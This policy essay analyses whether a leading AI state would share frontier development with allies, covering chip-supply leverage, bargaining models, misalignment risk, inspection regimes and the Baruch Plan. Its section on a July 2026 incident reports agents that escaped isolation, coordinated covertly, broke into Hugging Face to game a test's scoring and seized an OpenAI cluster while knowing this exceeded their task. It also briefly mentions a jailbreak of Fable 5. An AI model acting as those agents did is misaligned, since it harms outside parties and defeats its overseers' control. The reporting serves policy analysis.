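Other countries' strongest means of pressuring the United States involve chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits of the most advanced chips. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* reports that ASML has built 340 EUV machines, says it knows where each one is, and has its own engineers handle the components it sends to customers. If the Netherlands cut off the factories that supply American companies, production would suffer, though perhaps not at once. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that yields at Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months if they were denied servicing for ASML's older machines. If EUV machines deteriorate at a similar rate, Washington would have about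 a year to retaliate.

A leading state can pressure other states in many ways. Brookings lists licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts, trade measures on semiconductors and pressure through security relationships. American export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign firms make with American technology. Such pressure seems to work. RUSI's *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML* recounts how the Netherlands has repeatedly restricted exports to China after American demands.

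In late 2026 the Dutch did resist the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress that would give allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing ASML's older machines in China, or face American enforcement. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on Reuters. But his government was defending ASML's right to sell, whereas a boycott of American customers would mean giving up sales.

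MacAskill's other supply threat, to sell to China instead, is more believable in a mild form. China provided about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and Global Times' *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* reports that the company expects about 20% in 2026. The Netherlands could plausibly refuse to tighten its controls further. Sending China EUV machines, which the United States has blocked since 2019, would be a much more serious step.

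Japan and South Korea have similar leverage and similar reasons not to use it. Along with Europe, they supply wafers, specialised materials and the high-bandwidth memory chips that feed data to AI processors. But they depend on American processors, AI models and military protection. Brookings advises middle powers not to use these supplies to apply pressure, because that would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid.

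Taiwan has the strongest physical hold on chip supply, since its company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it needs American support against China too much to threaten Washington. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, so the main factories would at first be outside the project meant to secure their output. The United States could also secure chips without sharing control. MacAskill suggests that governments encourage TSMC to expand by committing to buy very large numbers of chips in advance, which Washington could do alone.

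The other threats he describes are also hard to believe when they come from allies. Closing their markets to American AI would deprive their own firms of the best models, though Chinese open-weight models would reduce the loss. It is also implausible that Japan or the Netherlands would launch a military strike on an American data centre.

MacAskill replies that the threats may not need to be very credible, because his plan requires little of the United States. The large-gap case of the bargaining model partly supports him. The leader would lose 12.4 if the laggards withheld supplies, and a deal becomes possible once it sees a 16% chance that they will carry out the threat. But the laggards could win only small concessions with a weak threat. At a 20% chance, they could obtain at most about 5.6% of the project's value, well short of what MacAskill's plan offers other countries and investors,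 unless those countries and investors pay full value for most of their shares.

### Electricity or an intelligence explosion

How much the leader values each item depends on what it expects AI to become. MacAskill contrasts two outlooks. In one, American leaders think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet did. In the other, they take seriously an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI so quickly that algorithms might become 100,000 times more efficient within a year and the economy might double every year.

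If AI resembles electricity, cost-sharing matters more relative to the other benefits, because AI is not valuable enough for the leader to pay almost anything for it. But private investment would make even that benefit small, and allies would have little reason to risk their trade or security by threatening supplier boycotts. A government that expects an explosion would care less about money and more about priority access to chips. Other states might fear losing all their power and accept sacrifices that seem absurd today. Checks on abuse would also matter more, since whoever controlled the AI could dominate everyone else. MacAskill thinks a shared project is more likely if American leaders expect an explosion, but that they are more likely to hold something close to the electricity view.

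The same expectation makes keeping control more valuable. In the bargaining model, multiplying the prize by ten raises the leader's race value in the large-gap case to 874 and the laggard's to 46, for a total of 920. If delay and administration still reduce the project's value by 5, the project is worth 945, so a deal becomes possible. If that reduction also grows tenfold, the project is worth only 900, and there is no deal. A month's delay could lose far more value during an intelligence explosion than it would now, so expecting one strengthens the case for a shared project only if the project can decide quickly or greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe.

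### When a partner gains more

A leader may also refuse a deal that would make it richer because a rival would gain more. Political scientists call this a concern for *relative gains*. Suppose a deal is worth 5 to the United States and 12 to China. If the United States subtracts half of China's gain from its own, as in the bargaining model's rivalry calculation, it values the deal at −1 and refuses.

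The argument belongs to realism, a school of international relations that starts from the fact that no higher authority protects states. Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) used it against scholars who believed that institutions could help states cooperate even without such an authority. Open University's *Relative gains*, which applies the argument to the United States and China, gives two reasons for the concern. A partner may turn its gains into military strength, and the side that depends less on the other may exploit it.

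Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, replied that concern about relative gains is a serious obstacle to cooperation between two states but a much weaker one when there are more than two. For example, suppose the United States gains 5 from a deal but values it at 5 minus half the average gain of four other states. If only Canada gains 12, the average is 3 and the deal is worth 3.5 to the United States. If all four gain 12, the deal is worth −1, the same as if Canada were the only other state. In this example, a larger group helps only when most of the others gain little.

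The reply remains disputed. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal offered a further proof that did not depend on them. Mosher argued in *Relative Gains Concerns* (2003) that analyses of larger groups still relied on two inaccurate assumptions. The doubtful step in the example is averaging, because a government that fears China will not fear it less when Canada joins. Snidal accepted that relative gains may affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate. Two states dominate AI, so his result supports a project with many allies more strongly than one that includes China.

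An ally's gain may not harm the leading state. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models a leader deciding whether to give a laggard technology that helps it produce both consumer goods and weapons. The two remain at peace with probability σ. Otherwise they fight over their combined output, and each side's share depends on its share of the weapons. If peace is certain, neither side arms, and the leader has no reason to object to the laggard's gain.

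Their model implies that when war is possible, a laggard with less than (1 − σ)/4 of the two countries' combined productive capacity, where σ is the chance of peace, puts everything it has into weapons. A small improvement in its technology then only makes it more dangerous. The threshold is 20% when the chance of peace is 0.2 but only 2.5% when it is 0.9, so a leader can safely help a much weaker ally but not an equally weak enemy.

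Data on cross-border patents from 1995 to 2018 fit the model. Transfers from leaders to laggards were less frequent than other transfers when the countries were in conflict and when the gap was wide. But patents are a rough measure of shared technology, and the data cannot show what leaders would do with something as powerful as advanced AI.

In *Partners and rivals*, Tucker (1991) argues that the weaker partner must compensate the stronger for its loss of position. In his model, the stronger partner gains most from working together when the gap between them is moderate, and less when it is very large or close to zero. He tested the model on only two French and German military aircraft projects. In an AI project, the compensation could be money or a promise to supply chips and machines only to members.

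### Cheaper ways to get the same things

The leader can get several of these benefits without a joint developer. Selling access to finished models brings in foreign money while the weights stay in the country, and the seller can cut off access at any time, though that power also worries customers. After the June 2026 directive, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The suspension gave buyers a reason to keep an alternative ready, even a weaker Chinese one.

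An alliance on supply chains can secure materials and machines without giving partners a vote over frontier AI. The American-led Pax Silica initiative has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. But it does less than a shared project would to reassure them about how the United States will use its AI. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter warning recipients against joining overlapping initiatives whose expectations conflict with Washington's. That warning could discourage them from building their own capacity, though Reuters, which reported the draft, could not establish whether officials would send it.

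Export controls directly protect the US lead over China, and allies bear much of the cost. ASML's finance chief estimates that a full ban on servicing machines in China could cut the company's revenue by 14–15%. But the US depends on those allies to enforce the controls, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, responded to the MATCH Act by saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Washington could offer allies votes and profits in a shared project in return for their agreement, but it has little reason to give up so much while pressure or a narrower trade deal might be enough.

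## Shared misalignment risk as a reason to pool

A leading state might share AI with its allies in exchange for money, chips or goodwill, but misalignment gives it another reason to share. An AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend could harm the state that built it as badly as it harms any rival, so a leader might give up part of its advantage simply to make its own AI safer.

### The argument step by step

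The argument starts from the claim that losing control of an advanced AI system would be a disaster for everyone, including its builder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the fullest recent statement of this claim. It explains that an AI's behaviour emerges from automated training, so nobody can adjust its weights to give it a particular goal. A capable enough system with the wrong goal might disempower humanity, deliberately or as a side effect. This claim holds only if developers cannot stop such a system. If they can always switch off a faulty model, misalignment is mainly a problem for their customers and gives a leader little reason to share.

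Racing makes a disaster from misaligned AI more likely because developers cut testing to stay ahead. But a slower pace helps only if developers spend the extra months testing and can find the faults. Scher and colleagues doubt that a short delay would be enough. Today's systems are too weak to take over, so researchers cannot yet test their methods on systems that could, and they may get only one attempt. If the problem takes decades to solve, a project that adds one year of testing will reduce the risk only slightly.

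A joint monopoly would remove the race. MacAskill argues in Forethought's proposal that, during an intelligence explosion, a developer would benefit greatly from being able to pause for even a few months. The project could also develop useful capabilities before dangerous ones and ban some applications outright.

Pooling reduces misalignment risk only if no strong developer stays outside. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. In the medium-gap example of the bargaining model, a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and a joint project 5%. Suppose a strong outsider is training in secret with probability h, and that this would bring the risk back to 15%. The project is then worth 90 − 10h to its members, compared with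 85 for a race. It loses half its advantage over a race at h = 0.25 and all of it at h = 0.5.

Finally, the leader has to gain more from the lower risk than it loses by sharing. In the same example, it expects 68 from a race and 72 from an 80% share of the joint project, so sharing leaves it better off, provided it accepts the 15% estimate.

### When the leader thinks the risk is lower

Suppose the leader puts the misalignment risk of a race at 8% instead of 15%, and nothing else changes. It now expects 100 × 0.92 × 0.8 = 73.6 from racing, so it demands a share of at least 73.6/90, or about 0.82. The laggard still believes the risk is 15% and expects 17 from a race, so it will concede at most 0.81. The two states can't make a deal, even though they agree about who would probably win and what the project is worth. No share is acceptable to both once the leader's estimate falls below 8.75%.

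Doubts about the risk are much less of an obstacle to pooling when the laggard holds them. Even a laggard that thought a race was completely safe would expect a payoff of only 20 from it, and so would concede a share of 0.78 to the leader. A leader that takes the 15% risk seriously demands only 0.76, so the two could still agree.

A leader that considers AI safer in general might also lower its estimate of the project's risk proportionally, from 5% to about 2.7%. The project would then be worth 92.3 to the leader, the leader's demand would fall to just below 0.80, and a narrow zone of agreement would reopen. The deal therefore depends mainly on how much more dangerous the leader thinks racing is than the project.

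Published estimates of the overall danger differ by far more than seven percentage points. Scher and colleagues cite 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, though their descriptions of the catastrophe differ. Clément Delangue, who runs the AI platform Hugging Face, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe "close to zero", according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). None of these figures separates the risk of racing from the risk of building AI at all.

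Rivals also cannot easily agree on the risk of misalignment by talking, because a leader gains if others slow down out of fear. When American companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, China's foreign ministry accused the companies' leaders of spreading "threat narratives", according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*.

### The Hugging Face incident

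In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 problems. Agents stuck on these problems rarely gave up. They exchanged messages through shared internal software, got access to the internet and searched other companies' systems for help. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the testing organisation METR with Redwood Research, counted more than 70,000 messages and files and about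 1,200 agents, roughly 700 of which joined the attack.

The agents seem to have broken in mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Most already had the right answer but wrongly inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained it, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Some agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task and carried on with it.

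The agents also took administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, so the company that built them was also a victim, as one would expect if the argument for pooling is right. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, six days after the main attack on Hugging Face. One of its teams had seen similar behaviour in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings.

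The incident's implications for more capable systems are less clear. *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* (Fernández-Macías, 2026) interprets it as obedience taken too far, since the agents broke their containment to serve an assigned goal and had none of their own. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote in an August 2026 summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Both accounts count against the idea that the agents were trying to seize power. They are less reassuring about accidents, because a system can do great harm while pursuing a goal that someone gave it. OpenAI eventually stopped these agents, but that does not establish that it could stop much stronger ones.

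METR's evidence also has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts. They did not assess the company's safeguards, so their report does not show whether commercial haste contributed to the failure. The argument for pooling depends on haste having contributed, since a slow and careful monopoly might have made the same mistakes.

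How far the incident should change a government's estimate of the risk depends on what the government thinks caused it. Suppose the leader thinks that either AI is hard to control and a race carries a 25% risk, or AI is easier to control and the risk is 5%. If the leader gives the first possibility a 15% chance, its overall estimate of the risk is 8%, which is too low for a deal. If such an incident is twice as likely when AI is hard to control, the leader should raise the 15% to 26%. Its estimate of the risk then rises to about 10%, which is high enough to make a deal possible again.

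If poor security would have produced the incident in either case, the estimate should stay at 8%. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on* (2026) cites critics who blame security lapses for many of the year's incidents, which also involved Anthropic, Google and Meta. OpenAI's own analysis also identifies misalignment as a cause, listing cheating on tests, persistence with seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

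Governments have reacted mostly with demands for information. Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese revealed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health-statistics portal in June, and complained that the company had taken too long to report it. US congressman Greg Casar called for mandatory safety testing, disclosure of incidents and international cooperation, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026).

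Experts quoted in Chinese state media drew a different lesson from the attack, which Hugging Face had analysed with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 after leading American models refused to help. They presented this use of GLM-5.2 as evidence for openness and against technological barriers (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, Global Times).

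Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. This is useful even to governments that consider catastrophe unlikely, because an intrusion by a runaway agent could look like a deliberate attack. But Donald Trump told a summit in November that the technology was "almost completely good", despite some "bad elements", and rejected "globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings calls a grand bargain or arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The incident has made governments more willing to talk, but there is little sign that it has brought the leading state closer to pooling.

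### Inspection or a halt instead

A government could accept the argument about racing and still reject a joint developer. If the danger comes from haste, states could agree on safety rules and have inspectors enforce them while their companies kept competing. In the medium-gap example, suppose inspection lowered the risk of that competition to 5%. The leader would expect 76 and the laggard 19, for a total of 95. A joint project is worth only 90, so inspection would be the better deal for both unless the burden of inspection reduced that total by more than 5. Even if inspection imposed no burden, the joint project would be worth more only if inspected competition still carried a risk above 10%.

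Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" also have practical objections to a "CERN". They think weak enforcement is a bigger problem for AI safety than a lack of research, so another laboratory would not help much. A new public laboratory would probably lag behind private companies unless those companies stopped, and merging the companies would be much harder than setting up an inspectorate. These supporters would start with a treaty banning the most dangerous activities and create the agency afterwards. Nuclear history only partly supports that order, since the IAEA was founded in 1957, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

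MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, would go further by halting progress towards AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council that could later admit other states. As an example, the draft bans new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power than about 16 H100 chips, worth some $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Existing AI services could continue.

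The draft also restricts research, probably its most intrusive provision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today, and a developer could do it without being monitored. Inspectors would therefore interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers as well as count chips. Members would respond to violations first with sanctions and then, if necessary, by disrupting the offender's project.

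A halt still faces the problem of outsiders, because it too must cover every country that could build such a system. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for a halt does not yet exist. A halt would also postpone the benefits of more advanced AI, perhaps for decades.

Defenders of a joint developer can reply that it shares those benefits among its members. Under inspected competition, the laggard in the example still has a four-in-five chance of losing and getting nothing. A cautious laggard might prefer a guaranteed 15 to a gamble worth 19 on average, and a cautious leader might also accept a lower average payoff for certainty. Inspection alone gives neither state that certainty, though the states could add a separate agreement to share profits or access.

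A joint developer may also be easier to monitor than competing national programmes. If only one organisation is allowed to train frontier models, any other large training run is a violation. Inspectors of competing programmes would have to decide whether each lawful run was safe enough, and would need to see far more of each company's work. This is an advantage over inspected competition but not over a halt, which also makes every large run a violation.

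The proposals can also work together. The Future of Life Institute's grant summary *IAEA and CERN for AI* describes a plan by Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University in which a shared project would centralise frontier training, and only countries that commit to safe computing practices could import large numbers of chips. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines inspection with a US-led partnership of allies and companies. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for ending the halt they propose. A joint developer might come after inspection, once states had some experience of checking one another.

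### Whether one project concentrates mistakes and power

If a single project does all frontier development, one mistaken safety decision affects all of it. Rival laboratories try different methods and can expose one another's errors. MacAskill also worries that a bureaucratic project could be incompetent enough to lose control of its AI, and that centralisation could reduce innovation.

That protection works only against errors the world survives. If any one developer's failure would be catastrophic, having more developers raises the chance of catastrophe. If three developers each carry an independent 5% risk of failure, the chance that at least one fails is about 14%. Competition is therefore most useful while mistakes are recoverable, as they were at Hugging Face, and the case for a monopoly is stronger once they are not.

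Concentrated power is a separate danger, because whoever took over the project would have no rival to resist them. Suppose the members of the medium-gap project see a 5% chance that one of them seizes it, and consider that as bad as a catastrophe. The project's value then falls from 90 to 85, which is what the two states expect from a race, so they gain nothing by cooperating. States that believe the project will prevent misalignment may still refuse to join unless they also believe that nobody can seize it.

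### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to share control of atomic technology. Its bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the previous year, so no government could doubt the danger. Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. It called for an international authority that would own or manage the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make material for bombs, license other atomic work, and promote peaceful uses.

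The plan drew on the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which American officials and scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, completed in March. The report rejected a system that relied on inspection alone, because inspectors of national plants would have to work out what each government intended. Under international ownership, any unauthorised plant would itself be a warning. The argument that a joint AI developer is easier to watch follows the same reasoning.

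The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether control or disarmament should come first. Under the American plan, other countries would open their territory to surveys and inspection and accept the authority's control over their materials. Meanwhile, the United States would release its knowledge in stages, but would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then arrange controls.

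Whichever side moved first would be exposed. The Soviet Union might reveal its resources and give up its programme, and Washington might still keep the bomb. The United States might destroy its bombs and then find that Moscow would not accept effective inspection. In the bargaining model, suppose the laggard would receive 22 if the leader completed the deal, but only 4.6 if the leader stopped halfway, after the laggard had abandoned its programme. If racing is worth 17, the laggard should join only if it sees at least a 71% chance that the leader will finish, which is more trust than most governments would have placed in a rival in 1946.

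They also disagreed about punishment. Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union expected most UN members to side with the United States, so giving up its veto would have meant accepting judgment by its opponents. The United States replied that an agreement would be worthless if the state that broke it could block the penalty.

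In December the Commission approved the main American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet opposition then kept the Security Council from adopting them. Historians disagree about whether any terms would have satisfied Stalin, who had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Shared danger did not persuade the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946, even though both had seen what the bomb could do. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a misaligned AI would endanger its owner too, whereas an atomic bomb mainly threatens the country it is aimed at, and building one could make its owner feel safer. A leading state in AI therefore has a stronger reason to cooperate than the United States had then. But it will act on that reason only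 if it believes in the danger, and no event has yet demonstrated the danger of misalignment as Hiroshima demonstrated that of the bomb.

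## What lagging states want and what they fear

The leading state can carry on alone if it rejects a shared project. Most lagging states cannot build frontier AI alone, but they can buy access to the leader's models, run open-weight models, or fund a frontier developer of their own, probably with partners. The better the best of these options looks to a lagging state, the more it will demand from a shared project.

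### Four ways to get advanced AI

The table includes two rough estimates of cost. In MacAskill's proposal for Forethought, the eight founders other than the United States together hold 15% of the equity and invest in proportion, so they would pay at least $150 billion towards the $1 trillion training run he expects. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) guesses that building a frontier developer outside the two AI superpowers would cost $500 billion over four years.

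| Choice | Cost | Distance from the frontier | Exposure to a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join a shared project | At least $150 billion among eight founders | None, if members get the full models | Depends on who holds the weights and data centres |
| Buy access | Users' fees | None for released models | Immediate |
| Follow with open models | Free weights, plus chips to run them | About four months in 2026, perhaps more later | Low for downloaded models, higher for future ones |
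| Build its own | About $500 billion | A few months at first, perhaps none after two years | High until the chips arrive |

Buying access is the cheapest way to use the best models, but it leaves a state most exposed to being cut off. A rich state can reduce that exposure by buying chips as well. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement to export tens of billions of dollars of advanced American chips to Qatar. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Washington can't switch off chips it has already let Qatar buy as easily as it can cut off an account, though it can block further sales.

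Open models better protect a state from losing access, because nobody can take back weights it has already downloaded. Brookings says near-frontier Chinese models are so cheap that they weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model. But it expects some regulators to refuse Chinese-controlled systems in hospitals or power grids, however cheap they are.

Leicht doubts that developers outside the United States can remain only a few months behind the leading companies. If the United States limits its strongest models to a few users, other developers can't train on the models' answers or even see what they can do, while the leading companies use their own best models to speed up research. He concludes that a second-place domestic developer wouldn't help if the United States restricts its strongest models and wouldn't be needed if it doesn't. This overlooks short interruptions,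 such as a hospital losing its American model for three weeks, when a domestic model four months older would still be useful.

Leicht's estimate for building includes about $275–300 billion for some three million advanced Nvidia chips and the data centres to hold them, $65 billion for staff, and $80 billion for measures such as electricity subsidies to keep the support of voters and industries. Abecassis and colleagues project a little over $20 billion for a leading cluster in 2028, but that covers only the machines for the largest training run. Leicht also counts the computing power for experiments and for the AI agents that do much of a developer's research. He admits that his chip figures could be off by a lot, so $500 billion is at best the right order of magnitude.

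Building its own AI also leaves a state dependent on American chips. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, according to Brookings. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), an American rule of 16 November requires licences for chip sales to five more countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) lists the five as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and reports an exemption for chips going to American companies that meet reporting requirements. A Brazilian firm may therefore need a licence to equip a data centre in Brazil when an American firm does not, which pushes Brazil towards buying access.

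Friendly relations with Washington don't guarantee an exemption. On 15 November the State Department announced that Singapore and eight other partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The next day the US issued the new rule, which treats Singapore as a high-risk route for smuggling.

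### What membership adds

Lagging states want the best models, but they don't need a shared project to get them if the leader will sell to them reliably. To persuade them to join, the project would then have to offer members something that customers don't get.

A lagging state might join a shared project to learn from it. Leicht writes that researchers who move between American companies take unpublished methods with them, so few secrets last long. Engineers from member states might learn in a similar way inside a shared project, if its security rules let them near the important work. This matters most to a state that still hopes to catch up, such as South Korea. Brookings cites Korean government figures showing that the country produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 for the United States and 35 for China, but judges that Korean models do not match the best ones.

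Members also receive a share of the returns. If a project costs $100 billion and produces AI worth $1 trillion, the eight founders that together hold 15% would contribute $15 billion and own a stake worth $150 billion. Customers would pay to use the same AI without owning any of it. Owning a share matters especially to a government that expects AI to replace workers at home, because income it used to tax as wages would become profits abroad.

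Finally, members get a voice in decisions about the AI. In MacAskill's proposal, the founders would vote on its basic aims, as well as on deployment and the release of weights. He argues that states outside an American AGI effort would have little control over the technology and might, at worst, lose all their power. A government that expects AI to make its owner militarily supreme would give up a great deal for a vote on such questions, but one that expects AI to resemble electricity would give up little, just as few countries demand a vote on how their neighbours design power stations.

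### How a junior place could become permanent

Joining could leave a lagging state weaker than staying out. Once a member gives up its own frontier training, its best researchers have to join the project, move abroad or find other work. Those who stay at home learn nothing new about frontier training, and their old methods go out of date. Investors have no reason to fund a domestic company that isn't allowed to compete. When members renegotiate, the state can no longer credibly threaten to leave and resume its own programme, so the leader can offer it less.

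In the medium-gap example of the bargaining model, racing is worth 17 to the laggard. Suppose the laggard joins the project and its own programme loses 20% of its value for each year it stands idle. After five years the programme is worth 5.6, so a leader free to set new terms could cut the laggard's share to little more than that. The programme might have lost value even if the state had stayed out, but at 7% a year it would still be worth 11.8 after five years. Membership would therefore reduce the state's bargaining strength by about 6, and the state should demand compensation or protection worth that much before it joins.

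Restarting would be expensive. Leicht's staff budget includes at least $10 billion to compensate recruits for the shares they would give up by leaving American companies. He also expects a state to learn less about those companies' methods from the people it hires, as the companies divide their secrets among more teams and rely more on AI agents. A state without a frontier model would lack the best agents for building one, and Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for this work.

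How much a lagging state should fear giving up its own frontier AI development depends on where its bargaining power comes from. New Zealand gives up almost nothing by promising not to train frontier models. The Netherlands' bargaining power comes mainly from ASML's machines, which ASML would keep making inside the project. France and South Korea have more to lose because they have their own AI developers, though neither country leads. China has the most to lose, because its frontier programme is the reason other states would want it to join. Members could offset some of the loss by learning from the project, but only if their engineers take part in the research. A member that gets only access to finished models would lose its own skills and gain few new ones.

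### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, customers learned how quickly a supplier's government could interrupt their access. Anthropic, a leading American developer, had just released Fable 5, a limited version of its more powerful Mythos model. It offered Mythos only to selected customers because the model was so good at finding flaws in software.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The directive did not order a general shutdown (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026), but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it complied by disabling both models for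 everyone. Its less powerful models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working (Fortune, 2026).

The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak* for Fable 5, a way around the model's safeguards. The company replied that the method found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. 9to5Mac, citing Axios, reports an official's account that another firm claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Anthropic had a commercial interest in downplaying the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence. Neither Anthropic's account nor the official's mentions misconduct by an ally. Leicht argues that the administration chose export controls because they were the strongest tool it could use quickly, and that it did not seriously consider the effect on allies.

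On 26 June the US government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day. The suspension had lasted almost three weeks, and foreign customers had to wait longer than some American ones. CNA also reports that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners.

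Allied leaders responded to U.S. AI restrictions by asking for access and promising to depend on it less. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Canada's Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence* (2026). Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* reports that European leaders united in calling for their own frontier models. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington but said Europe also had to catch up, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

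The G7 leaders met in France from 15 to 17 June and discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. He called the directive "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). France is far behind, however. Its leading AI company, Mistral, is reportedly valued at about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's valuation, according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*.

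### Whether the suspension makes joining more attractive

The suspension made buying access look riskier, but it also gave states less reason to trust an American-led project. Which effect is stronger depends on how much a state already trusted Washington and what it would keep if Washington broke its promises.

Suppose bought access is worth 10 to a lagging state, and there is a chance d that the leader cuts it off when it matters, leaving the state with nothing. Buying is then worth 10(1 − d). Joining costs more, so it is worth 9 if the leader keeps its promises. If the leader breaks them, the member still has data centres and part of the model weights, worth 3, so joining is worth 9 − 6d overall. Open models are worth 6 whatever the leader does. In this example, buying is best when d is below 25%, joining is best between 25% and 50%, and open models are best above that. An event like the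 one in June raises d, which pushes a state that trusted Washington almost completely from buying towards joining, and a state that already had doubts from joining towards open models. If members kept nothing after a broken promise, joining would be worth 9(1 − d), which is always less than buying.

MacAskill's proposal would give other members some protection if the United States tried to cut them off. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and any six of the nine founders could unlock the encrypted weights, so six allies could in principle do so without American consent. But an American president, like the other founders' leaders, could shut down the data centres using their kill switches. That would deprive the United States of the AI too, though in June the government kept its order in force even when Americans also lost access.

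The directive's treatment of employees is a bigger problem for a shared project. A similar order to the company that builds the project's AI could immediately lock out researchers from every other member state. Before closing its own programme, a cautious state would want the treaty to exempt the project and its staff from national export controls.

### Free riding

A state may also stay out because it expects to get many of the benefits without joining, which economists call *free riding*. Suppose a project asks ten states to pay 10 each, and each payment makes AI safer by an amount worth 2 to every one of the ten. If they all pay, each gets benefits worth 20. But a state that refuses saves 10 and loses only 2, whatever the others do. It will therefore pay only if joining also brings it benefits worth more than 8 that only members get.

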